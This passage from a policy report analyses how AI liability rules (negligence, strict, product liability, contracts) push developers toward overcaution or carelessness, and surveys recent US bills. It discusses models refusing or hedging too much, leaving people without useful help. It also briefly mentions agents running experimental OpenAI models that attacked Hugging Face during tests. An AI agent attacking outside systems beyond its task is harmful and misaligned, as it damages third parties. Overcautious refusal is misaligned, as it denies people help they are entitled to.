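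There is better evidence that companies think about legal rules when they build AI agents. Some of the IBM developers in the interviews described earlier mentioned the consequences of breaking regulations, but regulation is not the same as liability. Researchers could isolate the effect of liability by recording how often the same models refuse, hedge or ask for confirmation before and after one state changes its liability law, and comparing the results with those from states where the law stayed the same. This comparison would be harder if developers used the same settings everywhere, because any adjustment they made in response to one state's law would affect users in every state.

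### What each rule encourages

The arguments so far suggest that each liability rule would make developers too careful about some harms and too careless about others.

| Rule | Possible excessive caution | Possible carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Physical injuries, where the standard of care is unclear | Financial and emotional harm, and risks the developer hasn't investigated |
| Strict liability for all harm | Useful abilities that a few people misuse | Catastrophes beyond the developer's assets |
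| Product liability | Injuries to customers | Harm from models the developer hasn't sold |
| Immunity when professionals use AI | Professionals may check or avoid AI too much | Errors that professionals fail to catch |
| Contracts between developers and customers | High-stakes uses, such as in hospitals | Harm to bystanders |

These are predictions based on the incentives, and the size of each effect is unknown. An uncertain negligence standard can also make developers careless if they expect to escape liability anyway. These rules do little for people who lose useful help when a system becomes too cautious, because they can rarely show that the developer owed them that help.

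Ramakrishnan points out that product liability may not apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, or to a stolen one. This gap matters more now that developers give powerful models work inside their own companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running experimental models in OpenAI's own tests, so treating AI as a product might not have helped the victims. Negligence law could cover such an attack if it damaged property, but might not cover purely financial losses.

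Some newer proposals focus on harm to outsiders. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Unlike a lawsuit, this request could come before anyone was harmed, and a developer that had avoided testing its models would have little evidence to offer.
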